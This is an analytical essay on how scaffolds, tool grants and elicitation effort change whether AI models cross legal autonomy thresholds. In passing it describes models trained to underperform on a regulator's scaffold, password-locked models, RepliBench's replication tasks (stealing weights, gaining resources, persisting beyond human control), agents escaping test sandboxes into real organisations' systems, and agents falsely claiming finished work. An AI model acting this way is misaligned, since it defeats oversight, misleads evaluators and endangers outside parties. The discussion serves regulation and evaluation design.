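Li and colleagues call the lower result an "information floor" rather than a limit of capability. Without the skill files, agents made up commands, which produced more than a thousand error messages. Between 39 and 65 percent of these runs ended within three steps. An employer would show a new employee how the software works, so a score from a test without instructions is weak evidence of how the model would perform in an office.

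The harness mattered mainly when instructions were missing. Without the additions, GPT-5.4 completed 1 percent of the tasks on OpenClaw and 30 percent on Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, whose built-in tool definitions supplied some of the missing information. With both additions, scores on the companies' own harnesses differed from those on OpenClaw by at most 6 percentage points. The gains may be smaller on new tasks, because Li and colleagues refined their instructions on the same tasks they used for scoring.

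The same study measured how often agents did something unsafe, such as sending confidential data to an outsider, on tasks designed to provoke such actions. On OpenClaw, the rate was 0 to 4 percent without the additions and 7 to 23 percent with them. An agent cannot leak a file if it fails to find the send command. A tester who left out the instructions would have wrongly concluded that these models were both incapable and safe.

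Memory between steps had a similarly large effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. Astra would therefore meet a 70 percent threshold only with the Provider Adapter.

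Extra computation does not explain this gap. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, and the other cost $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens, since a model that keeps its earlier conclusions does not have to work them out again.

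An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored differently under different harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own test, which retained the reasoning and compacted old material. Many readers then saw Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW points out in a correction to its own coverage that those two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models.

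François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's result with a rule for which harnesses are fair. He rejects any harness that was made to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports the settings and the cost. The skill files in ClawsBench would be hard to classify under this rule because they contain ordinary documentation that any user could have, but the researchers improved them by studying the test tasks.

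### One changed instruction

In Rodionov's study, changing a single instruction in the scaffold of an agent built on Codex affected its score. The baseline instruction was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The alternative told the model to continue while it was confident, and to stop and report any problem or doubt. The report went only to the controlling script, which gave no advice and told the model to carry on.

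On 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the instruction to stop and report when in doubt raised the mean score by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores for completing more levels and using fewer actions. The instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. It had no clear effect on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, where the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

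Two scaffolds made for the ARC-AGI-3 games scored higher still. In the first, the script restarted the level after each lost game. The model's description of the game already included this rule, but the model scored higher when the script applied it. The second, fully specialised scaffold also sorted the record by level and attempt, and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the mean score was 27.6 percent for the baseline, 34.9 with stop-and-report, 45.9 with scripted restarts and 53.2 with the specialised scaffold. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the baseline scored 89.6 percent and the specialised scaffold 97.9.

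In these games the higher scores did come with more computation. Rodionov's measure of token cost rose along with the score at every step, and for GPT-5.5 at high effort it was almost seven times as high with the specialised scaffold as with the baseline. The extra computation may have produced the gains, or the scaffold may have helped the model use what it already knew. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because an agent that plays well reaches more levels and so has more to do. Rodionov did not compare the scaffolds at equal cost, which would have helped to separate these explanations. (The section on inference budgets covers gains from spending more.)

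### Small effects and stable rankings

The strongest evidence for small effects comes from safety benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Across all models and benchmarks, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no effect. The type of scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent.

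The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to the model in separate calls, and combines the answers. The scaffold left the multiple-choice options out of most of these calls, so the model answered an open question instead. A tester who looked only at the final answers would probably have blamed the model for a fault in the scaffold.

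These results apply only partly to autonomy thresholds. A scaffold can add little when a model answers questions about bias, which it can do unaided, but the model needs one to repair software or search the web. The averages also hide large changes in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. These changes nearly cancel in an average over the two models, but a legal threshold applies to each model separately.

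On tasks that need an agent, a scaffold may change scores without changing how the models rank. According to Starace's summary, Franck Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) covers 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of a model's exact score became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the order of the models remained stable. Rodionov also cites a comparison across six benchmarks by Bandel and colleagues, in which model choice explained more of the variation than agent design did.

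Starace's own Level 2 results only partly agree with this. Sonnet comes fourth and Haiku last with every scaffold, but GPT-5.5 comes first with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. While the stronger models stay ahead of the weaker ones, the order varies among the leaders, whose scores are often too close to separate.

If models rank in the same order under different scaffolds, that ranking would help testers apply the European definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, as long as they use the same scaffold for every model. The ranking is much less useful for a fixed threshold such as 70 percent, because a better scaffold can lift several models over the threshold without changing their order.

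## A prescribed scaffold or the best available elicitation

If the choice of scaffold can change whether a model meets the legal definition of autonomy, a law has to specify how testers make that choice. It can prescribe one scaffold as part of a reference configuration and classify every model by its score in that configuration. Or it can require testers to elicit the best performance they can and classify the model by that result.

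A prescribed scaffold applies the standard reading of "can". Best available elicitation can only approximate the obtainable reading, because testers try only some of the configurations someone could build. Their best score may be lower than the best possible score, so a result below the threshold may only mean that they stopped too soon.

### One scaffold for every model

When every model runs in the same scaffold, a difference in scores reflects the models and chance, and a second tester can repeat the measurement. The regulator pays once to build the scaffold and then maintains it, which is cheaper than a month of engineering for each model. Developers also get fair notice, because they can run the test during training and learn before release whether the law will cover the model. Under best available elicitation, a model that was exempt in March might come under the law in June, with its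 weights unchanged, because a third party published a better scaffold.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found little sign that a common scaffold understates what a model can do in products its developer has built around it, as critics expect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, mostly uses two general scaffolds: ReAct, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions at each step and rate them before the scaffold carries out the best. It compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, by measuring time horizon, which here means the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR resampled the data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 percent of samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did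 better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Developers design these products for users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

The comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A general scaffold can also fall far short on particular tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's results with ARC Prize's two harnesses showed. A common scaffold seems to do well as long as it does not leave out something the model needs, such as its earlier reasoning. A regulator may not find out what is missing until someone tries another scaffold.

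Regulators also have no agreed scaffold to adopt. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluation hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, leaves scaffold design for agents to other documents. A scaffold's popularity is a poor guide to how well it elicits a model's capabilities. METR (2024) found that two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built on LangChain, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's own simplest agent. A law that prescribed either one would have required evaluators to use a scaffold that under-elicited the model.

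Even a good scaffold becomes outdated as developers change how models call tools and manage long tasks. METR originally wrote Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. A regulator would have to revise its scaffold from time to time, and new scores would not be comparable with older ones unless testers reran some older models with the new scaffold.

A prescribed scaffold can also favour one company over another. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Having a model that fits the scaffold well would help a company in a commercial ranking but put it at a disadvantage under a law that restricts high-scoring models.

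### Training for or against a known scaffold

Developers already train models for particular scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of METR's measurements, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.3 is "optimized for agentic coding tasks in Codex or similar environments". A developer could also train a model for a regulator's scaffold because, according to METR, anything a program can grade automatically can become a training environment. *How to game the METR plot* adds that developers are trying to improve on the kinds of tasks METR measures.

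On an ordinary benchmark, such training inflates the score. An autonomy threshold reverses the incentive, because a developer that wants to avoid restrictions wants a low score. It could train a model to mishandle the tool format of the regulator's scaffold, or to stop early when the prompt contains the scaffold's instructions, while the same model works normally in the company's own product. A milder form of the problem can arise without bad intent, because a model trained only on its company's tool format may be worse at using the regulator's.

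A model can recognise the scaffold whatever the task, so keeping the tasks secret does not solve this problem. A regulator could vary the wording of the instructions and the names of the tools between runs, and investigate any model that does far better in its developer's product than in the reference scaffold. Active elicitation is a more thorough defence. METR (2024), an example set of guidelines for testers, recommends it partly because a model may have been deliberately weakened, and retraining the model and rebuilding its scaffold makes such weaknesses harder to hide. The guidelines also suggest trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. If testers cannot recover an ability they know the model has, their low scores for other models are weak evidence that those models lack the ability.

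### The best score that testers can find

After a model is released, users can choose any scaffold they like. There is therefore good reason to base a law that aims to prevent harm on what users could achieve, and results from a single mediocre scaffold are weak evidence of that. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, likewise holds that only the best available elicitation reveals the upper end of a model's capabilities.

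The GPT-4 experiments give some idea of how much elicitation can raise a model's success rate. On 195 tasks, the raw model succeeded 5 percent of the time in a basic scaffold. After OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, the rate was 30 percent. METR then added better tools, adjusted the prompts and had a second trained model choose among eight proposed actions at each step. The rate rose to 38 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A tester who had examined only the raw model would have thought it almost harmless. Capable outsiders added little once the developer had trained the model competently, though METR had limited access to it and still expected substantial room for improvement.

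*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* tentatively suggests that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, except perhaps on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, because developers' own training now brings out more of what a model can do. If that is right, a competent general scaffold will usually come close to the best score on tidy tasks. But a regulator cannot count on this for any particular model, as the large gaps for Opus 4.7 and Astra in the previous section show.

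The search for the best available elicitation has no clear stopping point. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether engineers could get a model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would gain. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities, partly because a little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* suggests that even fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations might miss its best performance, because the model might do a task better with strategies no human would use.

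Legal drafting can leave the required testing effort undefined by relying on a single word. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies, a model reaches a cyber risk tier when "an elicited AI model" can, with 50 percent reliability, solve challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This wording specifies the task length and success rate, but how hard the tester has to try depends on the word "elicited". The template requires state-of-the-art techniques but does not specify how much work the tester must do.

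The rule also gives developers a reason not to look for higher scores. The invented model from the first section scored 38 percent in a simple scaffold and 64 percent after a month of engineering, against a threshold of 50 percent. If its developer runs the official test, it would be paying engineers for a month to bring itself under regulation, while a less diligent rival with an identical model would stay exempt.

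### How testers elicit in practice

A law can require much of the procedure that good elicitation follows. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute wrote to standardise its own work. Researchers first establish a baseline, to measure how much a new technique adds, and run a pilot study. They then fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. UK AISI still calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. An inspector would find it much harder to judge the quality of a tester's prompts than to check that the tester ran a pilot.

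The checklist also guards against leakage between the data researchers use to improve an agent and the data they score it on. Without this separation, elicitation can inflate the score. Suppose a tester tries ten scaffolds on the same hundred tasks, and each has a true success rate of 48 percent. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 56 percent. Reporting that score would put the model above a 50 percent threshold even though its true success rate is below it. On a hundred new tasks, the winning scaffold would score about 48 percent on average.

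METR's guidelines build the whole process around this separation. Testers improve the agent on a development set and take the official score from a test set. They sort the agent's failures by what it would take to fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. The model refuses on ethical grounds, or the scaffold accidentally cuts off the instructions. Testers fix these wherever they appear, including on the test set.
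- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to reduce these on the development set, then leave any that occur on the test set.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes. Testers can fix these on the development set or treat them as spurious.

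The guidelines also let testers stop once they have dealt with all spurious failures and either every other major type of failure or the five most important causes, even if new ones are appearing. An outside reviewer can read the records of the test runs and check whether each remaining failure meets these conditions. The testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient, which treats the score as a lower bound on what the model could do. METR calls the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. A law would need to tighten the option that lets testers count a run with a spurious failure as a success, because it credits the model with a task it never finished.

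METR's current practice is similar. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold for each model and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all, and check for runs that passed by cheating. This typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, including restarts after the infrastructure breaks, so a legislator could not use the figure as a number of engineer-weeks.

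Outside testers can do only as much of this as their access allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Testers send prompts and read outputs, including the model's reasoning and versions without refusal training | System prompt and a description of permissions, tools and scaffolds |
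| AL2 | Testers can also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens | Also the configuration of tools and data access |
| AL3 | Testers can also inspect and change the model's internal states and choose how fine-tuning adjusts it | Also the architecture of the developer's agent scaffold |

At AL1 and AL2, outside testers would have to build a scaffold without knowing how the developer's works. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the Code of Practice's 20 business days. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. If a law requires the best available elicitation but lets the developer decide how much access testers get, the testers may be able to do little more than prompt the model.

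Deeper access has drawbacks. Token probabilities can help a tester work out a model's size and design, leaked test methods could help attackers, and a long evaluation takes up staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 with existing safeguards, but they know of no external evaluator who has tried white-box testing (the deep access in AL3) on a closed model.

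### Rules between the two

A law could make the prescribed scaffold a minimum and require developers to report their own best result as well. The invented model would stay exempt with its score of 38 percent on the prescribed scaffold, but the regulator would also see the 64 percent its developer achieved. Reports would need the details that *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for, including the tools, the scaffold or how the tester developed it, and any fine-tuning. Developers would pay for both tests, but most already do internal elicitation, so the extra cost is modest. However, a developer could choose which result to report as its best. Even with an honest report, a model known to have passed wrongly would stay exempt, because the higher score has no legal effect.

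The law could instead count the higher of the two scores. The invented model would then cross the line, and a developer could no longer stay under it by training the model to score low with the reference scaffold while reporting excellent results with its own. But this rule would discourage developers from looking for better scaffolds, because a developer who never finds the 64 percent score has only the 38 percent to report. Legislators could weaken this incentive by counting every score that the company advertises or uses in internal decisions. To keep a high score from counting, a company would then have to keep it from its customers too. The rule would wrongly catch some models if developers had tuned their scaffolds on the test tasks, so the regulator should rerun the higher-scoring scaffold on new tasks.

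A fixed effort allowance limits how long testers search for the best scaffold. The law might allow two qualified engineers 20 working days and a stated computing budget, with the developer paying a fee to an independent tester. Developers could still waste the allowance by providing slow or faulty access, so the 20 days should start only when access works. The test could also wrongly pass a model that needs an unusual scaffold, but testers can report how the score grew. If the best score at the end of each week was 38, 45, 46 and 46 percent, more work would probably add little. Scores of 38, 42, 46 and 49 percent would mean the model was still improving when it finished below the threshold, and the regulator would have good reason to extend the test.

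Some companies and testers match their elicitation effort to a particular kind of user, as the Code of Practice does with misuse actors. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed a company policy that scales elicitation to the resources of such actors, gave it 75 percent on this criterion and criticised it for not explaining what resources it assumed. The company pays for this kind of test, and if it also describes the user, it can choose a weak one and get a false pass. If the regulator describes the user instead, for example as three experienced programmers with two months and €100,000, it has to update the description often, because once one expert publishes a good scaffold, any amateur can download it. If the regulator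 assumes too much skill, the law will cover models from which the people it worries about could not elicit the same performance.

Finally, a regulator could let outsiders challenge a finding that a model is below the line. METR similarly suggests that another team should try to improve significantly on the testers' result. Anyone who found a permitted configuration that took the model over the line would submit it, and the regulator would rerun it on tasks that no challenger had seen. The rerun is essential because, with hundreds of entries, some would cross the line by luck. Developers would pay for a prize fund to cover the winners' costs, and unsuccessful challengers would bear their own. The developer's rivals would have a motive to enter, but that is harmless if the rerun is sound. A finding that survived would still not prove that the model is below the line, because a criminal group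 with a better scaffold would not submit it.

If a challenge opens to the public only after release, a false pass lasts until somebody succeeds, and by then a model with downloadable weights can't be withdrawn. For those models, the regulator would have to hold the challenge before release and give selected teams enough access to fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

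## Tools, network access, credentials and money

A scaffold can carry out a tool call only if the tester has connected the tool to a working system. If a test asks a model to send an email but provides no mail account, a model that writes a good email fails and gets the same score as one that cannot write emails. A definition of autonomy therefore has to specify what the model may use, from a command line to a payment card.

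### What a tester can grant

The grants below are ordered roughly from least to most extensive. The last column describes a failure on a task where the missing grant would have helped.

| Grant | Work it makes possible | What a failure without it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Giving advice, or writing code that a person then runs | Not applicable, since every test includes it |
| Code execution | Running programs and correcting them after an error | Little, because the model could not see its own errors |
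| Files | Changing existing documents and code; keeping notes during a long run | Nothing if the material was in the files; more if the tester pasted it into the prompt |
| Search | Finding facts newer than the training data | That the model did not know the fact, but not that it could not have found it |
| Full browser | Filling in forms and using web applications | Nothing if the service works only through its website |
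| Live internet | Downloading software; dealing with outside services and people | A good deal about self-contained tasks, nothing about tasks that involve outsiders |
| Accounts and identity | Sending mail, publishing code, entering into agreements | Nothing about how the model would use an account |
| Payment | Buying data, services or labour | Whether the model can find a free route, if one exists |
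| Cloud computing | Large calculations, training other models, running on after the first machine stops | Nothing if the work exceeds the test machine's capacity |
| Starting other programs | Services that keep running, scheduled jobs, further agents | Little about work that one agent can do in sequence |

A model's failure at a task is evidence about the model only if a competent person with the same tools, network access, credentials and money could have done the task. A good programmer can repair some faulty software just by reading the code, so a model's failure to repair software when it cannot run code is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Nobody can rent a commercial server without an account, so a model's failure to do so is not evidence about its ability.

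The grants overlap more than the table shows. A system with a command line on a machine with an open network connection can also search the web, download files and open free accounts. "Code execution" can be one of the smallest grants or one of the largest, depending on the machine's network access, so a definition should state what each tool can reach as well as its name.

### The same work through different tools

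Two testers can give a model access to the same services and still get different scores because the tools take different forms. Starace's comparison of scaffolds could not isolate this effect because the ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two. Later studies varied the tools and kept most other things the same.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on simulated office work with five sets of tools. One set was a catalogue of typed tools, functions that each do one job, such as sending a message to a channel. Another was bash alone, a command line that can run any program. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 174 tasks in a simulated software company, Opus's average score, including partial credit, rose from 45 percent with the catalogue to 69 percent with bash, and GPT-5.5's rose from 45 to 67 percent. Both models would therefore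 meet a 50 percent threshold with bash but not with the catalogue. Bash also cost less, and it cut Opus's token use by 72 percent.

The gain was smaller on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, at 7 points for Opus and 5 for GPT-5.5. The choice of tools made the least difference in legal work and the most in software engineering. A command line seems to help when an agent has to move data between applications, but much less when the hard part is professional judgement.

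The researchers also let the models write programs that could call only the functions in the catalogue. These programs could use loops and chain calls together, but the scores stayed well below those with bash, by 21 points on average on TheAgentCompany. Most of bash's advantage therefore seems to come from what a command line can reach, though the restricted programs also failed often. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60-tool catalogue for TheAgentCompany themselves, and it did not cover everything a command line could reach, so a better catalogue might have narrowed the gap. Giving the models the catalogue as well as bash brought no detectable improvement over bash alone on either benchmark.

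The format of a tool call can reverse which of two models scores higher. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on calling functions either in JSON, a standard format for structured data, or in short Python programs. GPT-4o got 81.9 percent of 309 test items right in JSON and 55.0 percent in Python, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 72.2 percent in JSON and 82.8 percent in Python. GPT-4o and two other models scored lower in Python because they wrote line breaks as literal characters, which crashed any program longer than one line. Under METR's guidelines, this easily fixed fault would probably count as a spurious failure. A regulator who required Python calls without fixing it would underrate those three models by 20 to 27 percentage points.

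Other studies compared models that use commands with models that use the screen, receiving screenshots and outputting mouse clicks and keystrokes. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications and checked the final results the same way for both methods. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1 percent of the tasks by screen and 24.3 percent using a set of ready-made commands for each application. On spreadsheet tasks, it completed 61 percent by screen and none by command.

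The command-line agents were also limited to a catalogue of commands, which may be why these results seem to contradict the advantage of bash. Zhou and colleagues did not let the agents edit files directly or write programs that bypassed the commands, and the original commands could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the checks. After they filled the gaps in the commands, the best command-line agent's score rose from 48.2 to 69.3 percent, higher than that of any agent that used the screen. They had used the checks to find the gaps, so they treat the higher figure as an upper bound.

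Agents score nearly the same by screen and by command line when both methods allow the same operations. In *WeaveBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 79.1 percent by command line and 77.3 percent by screen on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, although the command-line agent needed about half as many steps. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), successive models in Google's Gemini Flash series used the same software operations by screen and by text commands on tasks from four competitions. The two scores were within four points of each other each time, and the screen score was higher in two of the four.

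A legal definition can leave the form of the tools fairly open if it requires them to be sufficient for every task. Before testing any model, the tester should show that every task can be completed with the permitted tools, for instance by having a person or a script do it. Otherwise a low score may result from missing tools rather than from the model's lack of ability.

### How RepliBench divides up autonomous replication

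Some of the tasks that worry legislators most require many of these grants at once. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself from machine to machine without human help, takes access to the weights, somewhere to run them and a way to pay for it. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from 2025, tests the parts separately. Its designers adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works back to everything it requires. They arrived at four capabilities and wrote 20 families of tasks to measure them:

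- Obtaining weights: the agent copies a set of model weights to another server, against security measures of varying strength.
- Obtaining resources: the agent acquires money or computing power. Tasks include signing up for a cloud account and passing a simple identity check of the "know your customer" kind that banks use.
- Replicating onto compute: the agent sets up working copies of itself on other machines, and each copy has to be able to do the same.
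- Persistence: the agent keeps its access to those machines and avoids coming back under human control.

All tests ran in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems. Where possible, UK AISI replaced outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers with simulations. The cloud sign-up, for example, included imitation email and text-message verification.

UK AISI tested seven models. The best model had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The models did well where an interface was clearly defined, as on the websites of cloud providers. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All seven failed the identity check, and they had trouble setting up lasting copies from scratch and getting past the more realistic protections around weights.

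Some failures may have had little to do with ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, stopped early despite instructions, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated. UK AISI expected the identity check to become much easier for later models because image generation was improving quickly.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* extends these results to the third quarter of 2025. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to replicate onto new machines and keep access to them. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

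The benchmark is better evidence that a model cannot replicate itself than that it can. A model that fails a necessary task cannot replicate, provided that the analysis identified the necessary tasks correctly and the tester elicited the model's abilities well. Passing every task is weaker evidence, because real replication requires completing the steps in sequence and without detection. UK AISI also notes that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions.

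What an agent needs to copy itself depends on what counts as a copy. An agent could copy only its scaffold and keep calling the original model over the internet as a paying customer. It would then need an account and money, but it would not need to steal the model's weights or run them.

### Supplying a resource and testing whether the model can get it

If a test supplies a cloud account, it cannot measure whether the model could have opened one. Without the account, though, a model that fails the identity check never reaches the rest of the task, so the test may measure only whether it can open an account.

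Suppose a model tries ten times to open a cloud account and put a working program on a rented server, and fails the identity check every time. When the tester supplies the account, the model succeeds in eight of ten attempts. It scores 0 percent in the first test and 80 percent in the second, so it meets a 50 percent threshold only in the second. Let *p* be the chance of getting the resource and *q* the chance of finishing the task once the model has it. The second test measures *q*, while the first measures *p* × *q*, which is zero here however large *q* is.

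The relevant figure depends on the harm the law aims to prevent. A criminal who uses the model can open the account himself, so the relevant figure is 80 percent. For a system acting with no human accomplice, it is currently 0 percent. UK AISI drew the same distinction when it concluded from the failed identity checks that models would have trouble reaching the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". A cloud provider that dropped its identity check would immediately raise *p* above zero without any change in the model.

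Many published scores come from tests in which the difficult part of the task is already done. UK AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. In both, the model starts with access to the network and nobody defends it, so the scores measure only what an agent can do after a break-in.

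Other benchmarks drop the tasks that need credentials or money. *WeaveBench* left out eight OSWorld tasks that required credentials. Mak and colleagues used an older version of the APEX-Agents tools because the newer one included a paid financial data service. Both choices make sense in research, since every agent faced the same tasks, but a regulator could not learn from these scores how the models handle a login or a purchase.

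Testers also choose how much information to give a model. In the easy version of a biology test, UK AISI gave models the identifiers of the database records they needed, so it measured only whether they could query a database. In the hard version, models also had to work out which records to look for.

A definition can require two results for each restricted resource, one with the resource supplied and one in which the model has to obtain it. It should also state amounts, because "access to payment" could mean €20 or €20,000, and a model with the larger sum can hire people to do tasks it cannot do itself. If the model may rent computers and run copies of itself on them, it can spend its purchasing money on extra computation, which the tester has to count towards the inference budget too.

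### Simulated services and live ones

A simulation gives every model the same conditions. The tester can reset it after each attempt, and a second tester can repeat the measurement a year later. No real person receives the agent's messages. But somebody has to build each simulated service, and it is usually simpler than the real one. For example, a real payment company might block an account for suspicious activity hours after it opened, while a simulated one would do so only if its designer had included that check. Simulations can also lower a score, as happened when models refused to continue after detecting that they were in a simulation.

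The live internet is more realistic but changes daily, so two tests run a month apart are not quite the same. It can also contain the answers. While Mak and colleagues were preparing their study, agents with a command line took answers from the benchmark's public code repository instead of doing the work. The researchers then blocked access to the repository for all the runs they reported.

Live access also puts people outside the test at risk. In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents open internet access for a cybersecurity exercise so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases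 harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being watchful. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, which a later section discusses.

A model may be able to reach the internet even when the test configuration leaves it out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

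OpenAI runs some of its tests in isolated virtual computers and disables internet access for certain tasks, although at the time of the incident described here it still let models reach a source of software packages. In July, agents under test escaped from one of these environments and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached environments belonging to other outside parties. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

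These incidents all involved cybersecurity tests, in which the task is to attack something, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would misbehave while booking travel. They do show that somebody has to verify a test report's claim of "no internet access". Anthropic believes that checking every possible connection before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A legal definition could require both. The checks also help in interpreting scores, because a score from a supposedly closed test means something different if the model could look things up.

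UK AISI now requires a positive justification for live internet access and is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Many tasks need only a small part of the internet, which a tester can provide with stored copies of web pages, a local collection of software packages and a short list of permitted addresses. If a task requires a real service, the tester can get the provider's consent and use accounts set up for the test.

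A definition also needs a rule for when an agent completes its task by a forbidden method. It is better to exclude the attempt from the score, report it to the regulator and repeat the task with that method blocked. Scoring the attempt would either credit the model for solving a different task, if it counted as a success, or hide an ability that may be legally relevant, if it counted as a failure.

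### Choosing the grants

A rule could require testing a model with the tools it is expected to use, as the Code of Practice does at a minimum. If a company sells a model as an office assistant, the tester supplies mail, a calendar and files. This keeps the test close to ordinary use and avoids restricting a model for what it might do with a cloud account it will never have. But the developer describes the expected use, and customers can connect other tools afterwards.

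UK AISI examined more than 1,000 public connectors that link AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let an agent carry out transactions as well as read data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the connectors worked as claimed.

A second rule would give the tested system whatever a member of the public could obtain, perhaps within a day's work and for less than €500. This matches Aguirre's wording about what a system "can easily be made to perform", and it suits a law against misuse. The rule is hard to apply consistently because two testers will find different tools and new ones appear every week.

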